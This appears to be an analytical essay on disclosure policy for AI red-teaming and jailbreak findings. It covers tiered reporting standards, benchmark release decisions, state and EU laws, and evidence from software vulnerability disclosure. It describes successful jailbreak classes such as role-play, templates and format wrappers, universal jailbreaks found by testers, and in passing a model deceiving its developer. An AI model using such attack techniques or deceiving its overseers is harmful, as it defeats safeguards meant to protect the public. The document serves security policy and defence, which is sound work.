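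Tier 3 contains specific weaknesses, private test sets, and the training data that made a model better at a biological benchmark. Only those who need this information to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency, should have it. A wider audience can learn about a weakness once the developer has fixed it or after a set period. The Forum gives 12 months as an example. Evidence that a model can be exploited belongs in Tier 2 if it leaves out both the model's name and the method.

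Eight of the 18 items on the list can change tier depending on the results. Some of the experts thought a developer should disclose more when it claims its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable way to limit hazards, but it gives the public the least evidence about the models that most need scrutiny.

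The Forum's advice on naming vulnerable models is hard to reconcile. It favours naming a model that is already public, even at some risk, so that outside security experts can help, but it also advises against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Its members also failed to agree on how much to publish about techniques that raise a model's performance. Many experts wanted these published in full. The Forum suggested publishing the number of hours spent and the general principles, and sharing the rest privately.

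Anthropic's paragraph on Trajectory Labs shows how strict the tiers could be. It names the model and the general method that worked. The test concerned hacking, which the Forum's list doesn't cover, but if it had been a biological test, someone applying the list cautiously might have kept the method out of the public version until Anthropic had fixed the problem.

The 12-month period suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about two months after Fable 5.1, so a year-old weakness in a hosted model will often be in a version that few people still use. But downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep their weaknesses.

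### Omissions under the STREAM standard

Under the Forum's tiers, someone reading the public report can't tell whether anybody outside the company has seen the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a reporting standard meant to solve this. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

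A developer loses no points for omitting sensitive information if it meets two conditions. It must state in the report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. That party must then provide a statement about the information.

The standard also requires developers to publish at least one test question with a sample answer, but they can black out major parts if readers can still see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a fictional example that hides the pathogen, the trait and the genetic change. It keeps the structure of the question, the number of hidden steps and their approximate length, and it places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers learn how demanding the test is but get no usable biology.

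They treat safeguards similarly. A report must state which safeguards were switched on and whether the testers tried to get around them. For full marks, it must also describe how hard they tried, for instance in hours. The developer can leave out the methods themselves if at least one outside party has them. This keeps the working details private but still tells readers how much effort the testers made, which they need to know to interpret a refusal rate.

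STREAM improves on redaction alone because a second organisation can contradict the developer. How much this helps depends on what that organisation does, and the rule requires only a statement "relevant to this information", which could mean anything from confirming receipt to checking the developer's conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues also didn't want to make developers reveal proprietary methods, so a developer could use the same route to withhold a commercial secret that poses no danger.

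McCaslin and colleagues designed this version of their reporting standard for benchmarks and warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. They also give no credit for information that the developer has published only outside the model report, because outsiders should have the evidence in one place. Having it in one place would also help an attacker piece together details that are harmless on their own.

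### The MLCommons release test

MLCommons has applied graded disclosure to jailbreaks. For the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, it sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

MLCommons bases its release decisions mainly on whether publication would materially reduce an attacker's effort. It also considers how severe the weakness is, whether the weakness transfers to other models, how easily attackers could use it at scale, and whether anyone can repair it.

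MLCommons doesn't say how large a reduction counts as material. One way to make the test more precise is to estimate how many hours an attacker saves by copying a published prompt instead of finding a working one. Owiredu-Ashley's automated attacker took about 16 minutes per jailbreak, so a published prompt would save someone with that tool very little time. The same prompt might save a novice several days. MLCommons therefore has to decide which attackers it is worried about. For each type of harm, it considered how sophisticated the likely attackers are and whether they lack information or physical materials, since a published method helps much less when materials are the obstacle.

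The published results follow this reasoning. MLCommons names the broad classes of attack that worked best on average: role-play, templates, and wrappers that place a request inside a set format. An attacker learns where to start but not which of the eight models is most vulnerable to each class.

Companies choosing between those models can't find out either, because MLCommons doesn't break down each model's grade by type of harm or class of attack. Hazard is one reason. Another is that MLCommons can't yet give the margins of error it requires for such scores, because the benchmark has just 24 requests for each type of harm and its automated judge makes more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable.

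Another reason for secrecy is that developers who knew the test prompts could train their models to pass the test without making them safer. MLCommons therefore publishes the stages, rules and error rates of its scoring system, but withholds the models and settings it uses to judge responses. It contrasts this approach with JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark that requires researchers to release their attack prompts so others can reproduce the results. Public prompts make results easy to check, but the benchmark becomes less informative as developers train on them.

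### Managed access in biology

Biologists have already used graded access. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. The team told the software's makers privately, and several improved their software before the paper appeared. The public article reports the weakness and the improvement. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, controls the sensitive data and code and releases them in tiers after checking an applicant's identity, institution and purpose.

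Managed access fixes a problem in the botulinum case, where the missing sequence kept most groups from working on a treatment. A qualified laboratory can apply for access, and the decision is made by an organisation other than the one whose work the laboratory may want to criticise.

The precedent applies less well to jailbreaks. The protein data is needed mostly by screening companies and established laboratories, so an institution's name is a reasonable first check. But many thousands of companies build products on language models, and a lot of them are small or new. Jailbreaks also go out of date quickly on hosted models, so a prompt could stop working before a slow application was approved.

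### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union have adopted versions of the same idea. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The first of these state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was enacted in September 2025.

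New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the corresponding Senate bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and the law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

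The relevant European Union rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The chapter is part of a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | What developers must publish | What they may remove | Who receives more than the public | How long developers must keep the full text |
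|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A safety framework, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model | Trade secrets; details that would harm the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law requires them to withhold | The Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | 5 years |
| New York | The same | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services gets the same summaries | 5 years |
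| Illinois | The same, plus a summary of an annual audit and a redacted audit report | The same | The auditor sees the unredacted documents; the state's emergency management agency gets summaries of risks from internal use | 5 years; for audit reports, as long as the model is deployed plus 5 years |
| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | The European AI Office gets the framework and model reports | At least 10 years after the model's release |

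The state laws require a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risks with each new model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer can meet the requirement by including the summary in a system card. None of the three states specifically requires developers to publish attack classes, prompts or refusal rates, so the laws don't force them to release the details that most help attackers. The laws also don't guarantee that customers will get the test conditions they need for comparisons.

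A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception keeps the explanation from hinting at what was removed, but it also lets the developer shorten the explanation for the same reason it cut the passage.

State officials learn more than the public about internal use and serious incidents. California's emergency office receives summaries of internal-use risks every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These reports are exempt from public-records laws, and each state will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year. But the definition of an incident is narrow, covering cases such as a death after someone steals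 a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A newly discovered jailbreak that has not hurt anyone would usually not count.

Illinois comes closest to the Forum's middle tier. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The state gets less than the auditor because the developer sends the emergency management agency and the attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report, as *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also notes.

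Companies that sign the code give the European AI Office their framework and a report on each model, normally without redactions, and the AI Act requires the office to keep the information confidential. Of the four regimes, only this one routinely gives the full documents to a public authority.

### The trade-secrets objection

These laws also let developers keep information from people who are not attackers. Hattingh (2025) made this criticism in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, published in Lawfare two weeks before California's bill became law. He examined draft bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, and agreed that developers should be able to remove some sensitive details. But each draft let them remove whatever they considered necessary to protect a trade secret, and none included a way to contest that decision.

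Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value, including test procedures and knowledge of what does not work. Hattingh imagined a developer that invents an efficient safety test which rivals could copy if they knew its basic premise. The developer could lawfully remove the whole procedure from what it publishes, and the public would have no way to judge the test. Developers could also claim trade secrecy for information that doesn't qualify, because these claims are usually settled only when someone takes them to court.

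His criticism still applies to the laws as enacted, and in one respect it is now stronger. He found that the drafts outside California let the attorney general request the unredacted text. New York's amended act does not include that right, and Illinois's audit provisions give officials only a redacted report. None of the three states adopted his proposed exception, which would have stopped developers from using trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk.

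State officials have some power to challenge redactions. The laws allow only "necessary" redactions, and in California and New York the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. An attorney general could argue that an unnecessary redaction makes a document non-compliant, but would have to decide whether to sue without having read the redacted passage. The penalties are also small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

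New York's new office can consider further reporting rules, including one that would require developers to send it their frameworks, so it might obtain fuller versions without new legislation. For now, the law firm Akerman sees no clear mechanism in California or New York for verifying that developers follow their own frameworks.

Under the Illinois law, an auditor who reads both the redacted and unredacted versions could report that a cut was unjustified, because the redaction rules are in the same section as the duties the auditor checks. But that section doesn't explicitly allow the auditor or the state to restore the passage. Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or the expertise to settle disputed trade-secret claims.

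He proposed that developers submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the company a hearing. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already work similarly and let members of the public petition for a challenge. He also thought states should act early. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* the Supreme Court ruled that a federal agency could not publish pesticide data that it had promised to keep secret. If the first AI laws protect every trade secret, developers can later argue that they reasonably expected secrecy, and a stricter law will be harder to defend.

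His proposals would do little for attackers, since developers could still remove details on grounds of public safety, cybersecurity or national security. They would affect passages that developers hide from competitors. Concerns about information hazards do not justify hiding those passages, but readers often can't tell whether a passage was redacted for safety or security reasons or to keep it from competitors.

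### Who counts as trusted

All these arrangements depend on somebody deciding who can read the fuller version. The Frontier Model Forum includes "trusted members of the research community" in its trusted networks, but that description doesn't settle who qualifies as trusted. It also includes other AI developers, who can check whether a weakness affects their own models but are competitors and could use the information commercially. MLCommons has so far reported only the review by one of its own member organisations, a reviewer that is not fully independent.

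A trusted reader needs to be discreet, independent and competent, and the same person may not be all three. A rival developer may be highly competent but isn't independent. An academic critic may be independent, but the developer may not trust the critic to keep a secret. Illinois has the most definite rules. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to technical experts in the safety of these models. To keep the documents secret, the law lets the developer control how the auditor reads them. An auditor who can't take copies is less likely to leak the documents, but will also find it hard to repeat an experiment.

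Lack of expertise is a problem for governments too, because an unredacted report is of little use to an office without staff who can evaluate it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit leading technical specialists.

Every additional reader also increases the chance of a leak. If each of *n* readers leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative 2% chance per reader, this is about 10% for five readers and 64% for 50. For this reason, a developer might share a working jailbreak with a few people and a detailed method with many more.

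A short list leaves out people who could help. Owiredu-Ashley tested three leading models without belonging to any of these networks. A small company that runs an open-weight model has to protect its own service, but it may have no contact with them either. A network that admitted everyone who runs the model would include attackers.

Some rules base access on what readers need rather than on their character. The Forum would share a specific weakness with those for whom it is "decision relevant", and California restricts access to internal-use reports to officials with a specific need to know. A company can show that it runs the affected model, and a government office can cite its legal duties. An independent researcher looking for unnoticed mistakes has more trouble showing need, because they can't say what they need the full document for until they have read it.

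## What decides whether a disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Withholding, publishing and graded disclosure each work well under some conditions and badly under others. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire asked what those conditions are for computer networks. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked the same about AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They compare how much a publication helps people who would misuse a technology with how much it helps people who protect against misuse. Their framework leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as faster scientific progress.

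### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Publication gives attackers little if they already have the knowledge, would soon discover it, or can get it from one another. In a draft of its jailbreak severity scale, published in July 2026, Anthropic used the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

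How long testers take to find a flaw gives a rough idea of how soon attackers would find it themselves. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, says the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Three months earlier, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defence without finding one. Skilled attackers would have gained little from reading how to break GPT-5.5, but a working method against Anthropic's defence would have saved them much effort.

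Attackers must also be able to apply what they read. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but would not have made it themselves. The size of this group depends on what the publication contains. Schneier wrote in 2001 that the danger from a software flaw rises "by orders of magnitude" once someone releases exploit code, a working program that uses the flaw, because people can then run the attack without understanding it. Similarly, CNAS treats an openly published jailbreak prompt as more widely usable than an openly published jailbreak technique.

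In the framework, the same two tests apply to defenders. For a system card, the defenders are mainly people outside the company, such as rival developers, researchers and businesses that build on the model. They need staff and time to act on a finding, though publication may attract more people to work on a solution.

Defenders' work achieves little unless an effective defence exists and reaches the systems at risk. Some defences also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic, for example, set the filters on Claude Fable 5 cautiously, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests. If no acceptable defence exists, a disclosure only warns defenders about the weakness, even if they understand it perfectly.

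### Why software norms may not fit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people debating publication in AI had borrowed their concepts and conclusions from the older debate over disclosing software flaws. They accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but say that nobody can assume the same of AI research. A software company can usually change a few lines of code and send the fix to its customers, but some AI research produces tools that exploit people and institutions rather than software. If a technique makes forged video more convincing, the weakness is in how viewers judge what they see, which no company can fix by sending out an update.

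A jailbreak resembles a software flaw more closely than a forged video does, because a jailbreak affects a product that somebody maintains, but the comparison is still loose. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, points out that models behave probabilistically and have no clear line between exploited and unexploited states. The same flaw also often affects several companies' models, so whoever reports it may have to coordinate with all of them.

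Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many well-known AI weaknesses also have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers and made little progress. Software has a few such problems too, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that nobody can fully patch. The industry blocks specific Spectre attacks where it can and adds other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend handling unfixable AI weaknesses the same way, treating the general weakness as a class and each particular attack as a separate flaw. A developer might therefore block a specific prompt published in a system card within days but have no fix for the attack class named beside it.

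Fixing a single jailbreak sometimes takes more than a patch. In September 2025, the news site CyberScoop reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose attackers successfully use a technique to misuse a hosted model 2 times a month while few people know it, and 10 times a month once someone publishes it. Misuse continues at that rate until the developer fixes the weakness, and then stops.

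| Policy | Misuses per month | Months until the fix | Total misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Publication, quick fix | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Publication, slow fix | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Private notice, quick fix | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Publication leads to fewer misuses than secrecy if the fix arrives in less than 1.2 months, which is how long 12 misuses take at 10 a month. More generally, if the monthly misuse rate is *s* in secret and *p* after publication, and the fix would take *T* months in secret, publication leads to fewer misuses if the fix arrives in less than *T* × *s*/*p* months. Publication multiplies the misuse rate by five in this example, so the fix must arrive more than five times as fast.

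People deciding whether to publish rarely know how long the fix will take. If it will take either half a month or six months, publishing prevents seven misuses in the first case and adds 48 in the second. The expected total after publication is therefore below 12 only if the chance of the quick fix exceeds about 87%.

The break-even time is longer when attackers already know a lot. If the secret rate were 8 a month instead of 2, it would be 4.8 months. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a contest between software companies, their users and a hacker, reaches a related conclusion: disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws cheaply. The break-even time is also longer when the published description is general. If the secret rate stayed at 2 and publication raised misuse only to 2.5 a month, it would again be 4.8 months, so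 an attack class can be worth publishing even when an exact prompt is not.

An incomplete fix can cancel the benefit of publication. Suppose the developer responds half a month after publication, but a variation on the technique still produces 1.3 misuses a month. By the end of the sixth month, there have been just over 12 misuses, slightly more than without publication.

Schneier drew the same kind of sum as a graph of danger over time and called the area under the line the "window of exposure". He noted that for software, the danger never returns to zero after a patch because many people don't install it. If users in the example installed the fix at a steady pace over three months, publication would lead to 20 misuses in all. Silence would lead to 15, provided attackers learned nothing from the patch itself. Hosted models avoid this delay, so in this respect publication is safer for them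 than for ordinary software.

### When private notice works

Misuse is lowest, at one case, when a developer is told privately and fixes the weakness quickly. A developer that finds a weakness through its own red-teaming can get the same result by fixing the model before it publishes the system card. Publication can then speed up fixes only by embarrassing a developer that would otherwise delay, by bringing in outside help, or by alerting other companies.

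When outsiders find the weakness, the result depends on how the developer responds. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had fixed an attack on its ChatGPT Agent product within one business day of hearing about it from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. But Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen, then dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), 82% of AI vendors have no disclosure policy specific to AI. If a developer takes six months to act on a private report, the total in the example goes back up to 12.

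A deadline limits that delay. Suppose a researcher gives the developer one month's notice, and the developer does nothing until publication but then fixes the weakness in half a month. The total is 7 misuses. If the developer can't fix the weakness before the sixth month, the same deadline leads to 52. Deadlines are therefore useful when a company is reluctant to fix a weakness, but harmful when nobody yet knows how to fix it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that AI weaknesses without a patch may need longer deadlines. Schneier favoured full disclosure but opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems.

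The technique may also work on another company's model. The researcher might publish as soon as the first developer finishes its fix, which takes half a month. If the second company learns of the technique only then and needs a month for its own fix, its users account for 11 misuses. If the researcher had told both companies at the start and waited for both fixes before publishing, those users would account for 2.

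Secrecy helps only while attackers remain unaware of the flaw. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give three conditions for coordinated disclosure of software flaws: attackers must not already know the flaw, the company must patch it before they find it, and users must install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an attack. AI agents make all three conditions harder to meet. They make flaws easier for anyone to find, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

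Landolt and colleagues modelled an AI developer choosing when to give a new model to defenders and attackers. Defenders did best when they received the model first, because their results depended on their lead over attackers. Giving both sides the model at once could leave defenders worse off, because an attacker needs only a working attack, while a defender must build a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. The estimates of each side's abilities came from a panel of language models, so the study is better evidence that a head start helps than of how long it should be. The study is about access to models, but the same reasoning applies to a red-team finding that defenders receive before the public does.

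### Models that nobody can repair

If the technique works on an open-weight model and nobody ever fixes the downloaded copies, there would be 2 misuses a month without publication and 10 with it. After two years the totals would be 48 and 240, and the difference would keep growing. There is no break-even time because there is no repair for publication to speed up.

The difference is smaller if attackers would have spread the technique among themselves anyway. If they had done so after three months, the rate would have risen to 10 a month at that point even without publication, and publishing would have caused 24 extra misuses. For an open-weight model, the harm from publication therefore depends mainly on how long the technique would otherwise have stayed obscure.

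Filters on companies' own services and improvements to the next version can still prevent some misuse. CNAS suggests that governments help secure the likely targets if a jailbreak lets more people carry out cyberattacks. But as long as the technique would otherwise have stayed obscure, publication lowers the monthly rate of misuse only if these measures bring it below 2.

Developers of hosted models can also switch the model off, which developers of open-weight models can't do. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. Fable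 5 came back with an improved filter, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The suspension disrupted service for customers, but it stopped any misuse of the model while Anthropic worked on the filter.

### Four questions that divide the positions

The result of the calculation depends on how much publication increases misuse, how much it speeds up defence, and whether a private arrangement would do better. The arguments for different policies rely on different answers to four factual questions about these matters.

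| Question | Answer that supports withholding | Answer that supports publishing | Answer that supports graded disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did disclosure help attackers in software? | Yes, by more than it helped defenders | Less than it helped defenders | Yes, but mainly when it included exploit code |
| Do attackers copy published AI techniques? | Yes, even from general descriptions | Rarely, because they find or trade their own | They copy exact prompts much more than general descriptions |
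| Do defenders use the published detail? | Rarely, or they could get it privately | Yes, including many who belong to no trusted network | Most need only general findings, and a few identifiable groups need the rest |
| Can outsiders trust what developers withhold? | Yes, because independent readers can check it | No, because developers also hide poor safeguards | Yes, if an independent reader sees the full text and can object publicly |

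Supporters of withholding red-team findings could accept that disclosure made software safer and still argue, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, that the result doesn't carry over to AI. Evidence that attackers ignore published AI techniques would weaken their case more, because withholding would then protect hardly anyone.

The case for publishing requires more than showing that attackers ignore the detail. If defenders ignored it too, publishing it would be harmless but would prevent no misuse, except perhaps by putting pressure on developers.

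Graded disclosure needs the most specific evidence, because its supporters claim that the layers of a report differ in their effects. Choosing between grading and withholding would take evidence showing which passages attackers used, not just that they read system cards, and whether a less detailed version would have served defenders equally well.

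## What software security learned from publishing flaws

Software researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find, and a few have measured what attackers and defenders did afterwards. Most of these studies found that attackers move faster once a flaw is public, but they differ on whether attackers do more damage overall. Some of the most quoted figures are also weaker than they look.

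### From full disclosure to the 90-day rule

In the early 2000s, someone who found a software flaw could post it to a public mailing list such as Bugtraq. These posts sometimes included exploit code, and they often appeared before the software's maker had a patch to fix the flaw. The finder could instead report the flaw to CERT, a coordination centre that informed the maker first. Bodies like CERT published a flaw when a patch was ready or after a set period, typically 45 to 180 days, according to Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III*.

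This second route, coordinated disclosure, gradually became normal. SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, stopped listing exploit code in January 2003. By 2004 few people published a flaw before a fix existed, as Rescorla noted in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later popularised a fixed deadline. The maker gets up to 90 days to release a patch before the researcher publishes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. This limits how long a company can delay. The team later began waiting another 30 days before publishing full details, so that organisations had time to install the patch.

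### Whether publication speeds up repairs

Deadlines make sense only if companies respond to publication. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this with records from CERT and SecurityFocus, in work they first presented in 2005 and published in a journal in 2010. They concluded that early disclosure led companies to release patches sooner, and that companies were faster with flaws that CERT had disclosed, according to a summary by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*

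This supplies some of the evidence that Schneier's argument about pressure lacked. But CERT may have handled more serious flaws than other outlets, and companies would probably have patched those quickly anyway. A faster patch also protects only the people who install it. Rescorla found no good data on whether embarrassment leads companies to write safer software in the first place.

### Attacks on decoy computers

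Arora and colleagues measured attackers' behaviour with 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. Members of the Honeynet Project ran them on several operating systems. Arora's team examined traffic from nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to known attack patterns for 328 randomly chosen flaws. For each period, the team classed every flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched.

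A simple comparison of changes between periods suggested that publishing the average flaw added 0.74 attacks a day on each computer and that patching a published flaw removed 0.48, but neither figure is reliable. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the table used for these estimates records a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimated effect of publication to about 0.25, which is smaller than the original margin of error, and almost eliminates the effect of patching. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a burst of attacks on one or two could change an average substantially.

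The team also compared each flaw with itself over time. Publication was associated with 0.11 extra attacks a day, and a patch with a further 0.17. A third analysis accounted for how much time had passed and reversed part of this result. Patching an already public flaw sharply reduced attacks, while patching a secret one caused a spike. But this model predicts about 35 attacks a day on an unpatched flaw a year after publication, while such flaws averaged 0.45 in the data. Its estimates of the size of these effects are therefore not believable, even if the directions are right.

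The timing of first attacks is more informative. Attackers took an average of 40 days to use a flaw made public without a patch, but only 16 days when a patch came with the announcement. Arora and colleagues inferred that attackers locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code. They also thought attackers would do this only if they expected many users to install the patch late.

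Honeypots mostly attract crude attacks that sweep the internet, and they reveal little about attackers who choose a particular victim. They also can't show how many attacks would have succeeded against a properly defended computer.

### Alerts from 960 companies

Ransbotham and Mitra had much more data. An American security company gave them alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 of its clients during 2006 and 2007. They compared flaws posted to a public forum with flaws disclosed only through bodies such as CERT, and adjusted for differences such as the type of flaw and how hard it was to exploit.

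Attacks on the publicly posted flaws spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more companies, but the volume of attacks was about 3.6% lower. The researchers also report that public posting raised the risk of a first attack on any given day by 49.7%. That number is a raw coefficient of 0.497, and in this kind of model the coefficient is the logarithm of the ratio between the two risks. The ratio is about 1.64, so the increase was closer to 64%.

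Ransbotham and Mitra argue that the volume of attacks was lower because public posting alerts attackers and security companies at the same moment, so the companies hurry out countermeasures and attackers lose interest sooner. However, all 960 firms were paying for this kind of protection. Ransbotham and Mitra thought unprotected organisations could well face more attacks, as attackers turned to easier targets.

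They also counted a flaw as publicly posted if it had ever appeared on a forum, even if CERT had handled it too. Mixing the categories this way probably makes the differences look smaller than they were.

Mitra and Ransbotham's later paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), again found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further, but the total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, attacks started earlier and also ended earlier. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, they wrote that the earlier end suggests countermeasures also arrived sooner, so their results don't necessarily favour limited disclosure.

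An equal number of attacks doesn't mean equal harm. Alerts record attempts whether or not they succeed, so they can't show whether full disclosure causes more break-ins or fewer. It could cause more, even with the same number of attempts, because attempts made before countermeasures exist are more likely to succeed. It could cause fewer if it brings countermeasures forward by more than it brings attacks forward.

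Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers take advantage of busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention. AI systems now find thousands of flaws, as Anthropic's public ledger of findings illustrates, so defenders may be in a busy period most of the time.

### Exploit code that arrives before the patch

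The strongest claims against early publication come from two reports on exploit code. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, gave the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, data for both reports.

The first, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, covers 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019. Attackers had used all 473 by the middle of 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation began an average of 47 days earlier. For those flaws, attackers had the advantage for 12 of the 15 months studied, compared with about nine months across all 473.

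The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* extended the analysis to almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, with repair records from nearly 500 organisations. The gap grew to 98 days. Organisations also took longer to fix flaws whose exploit code had come first, averaging 63 days in the first year compared with 53.

Cyentia Institute tested three explanations. It rejected the idea that early exploit code helps defenders by speeding up repairs, because repairs were slower. It also rejected the idea that early code merely helps defenders notice attacks sooner, because the patterns that security software uses to recognise an attack came out later in these cases. The remaining explanation was that early exploit code helps attackers, and the firm said it had ruled out every alternative.

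The analysis had not ruled out that slow patches, rather than exploit code, caused some of the 98-day gap and some of the extra ten days of repair time. The 98 days are measured from the patch's release, so if a company releases a patch three months late and attackers behave exactly as they would have anyway, their attacks appear three months earlier. A late patch also gives people more time to release exploit code first, so the group with early exploit code probably contains more late patches. Repair times have the same problem because Cyentia Institute counted them from the flaw's publication, which includes any time spent waiting for a patch.

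The comparison between flaws with and without public exploit code has a second problem. Such code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% both had public code and were exploited. Attackers therefore exploited a fifth of the flaws that had public code and only about 2.6% of the rest. Among the exploited flaws, those with public code accounted for nearly 15 times as much activity and affected six times as many organisations as those without.

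But a serious flaw in popular software attracts both attackers and people who write exploit code. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flaws are attractive to both groups. Attackers use 40% of the attractive flaws and 1% of the others, regardless of whether exploit code is public. Researchers publish exploit code for half of the attractive flaws and 2% of the others. Attackers will then have used about 30% of the flaws with public code and 3% of those without, even though the code had no effect on which flaws they used.

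Following the same flaw before and after somebody releases code for it would be more convincing. Browne and colleagues did something like this around 2000 with records of break-ins. According to Rescorla, intrusions were fairly rare while attackers had only a description of a flaw, and rose dramatically once tools for exploiting it were available. The sample was very small, as Arora and colleagues pointed out, but the result fits Schneier's view of exploit code.

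### Public attack tools

Security professionals also publish more general tools for breaking into systems, so that others can test their own defences. At the *VB2020* conference in September 2020, Litvak (2020) presented a map of which attackers were using these tools. Litvak, then at the security company Intezer, compiled the possible code patterns of dozens of open-source libraries and searched a large database for malicious programs containing them. The search revealed borrowed code that security companies had not reported.

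The map covered 129 tools, whose users ranged from low-level criminal gangs to state-sponsored groups (Information Security Buzz, 2020). PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reported that attackers most often borrowed code for injecting programs into a computer's memory and software for controlling a computer remotely.

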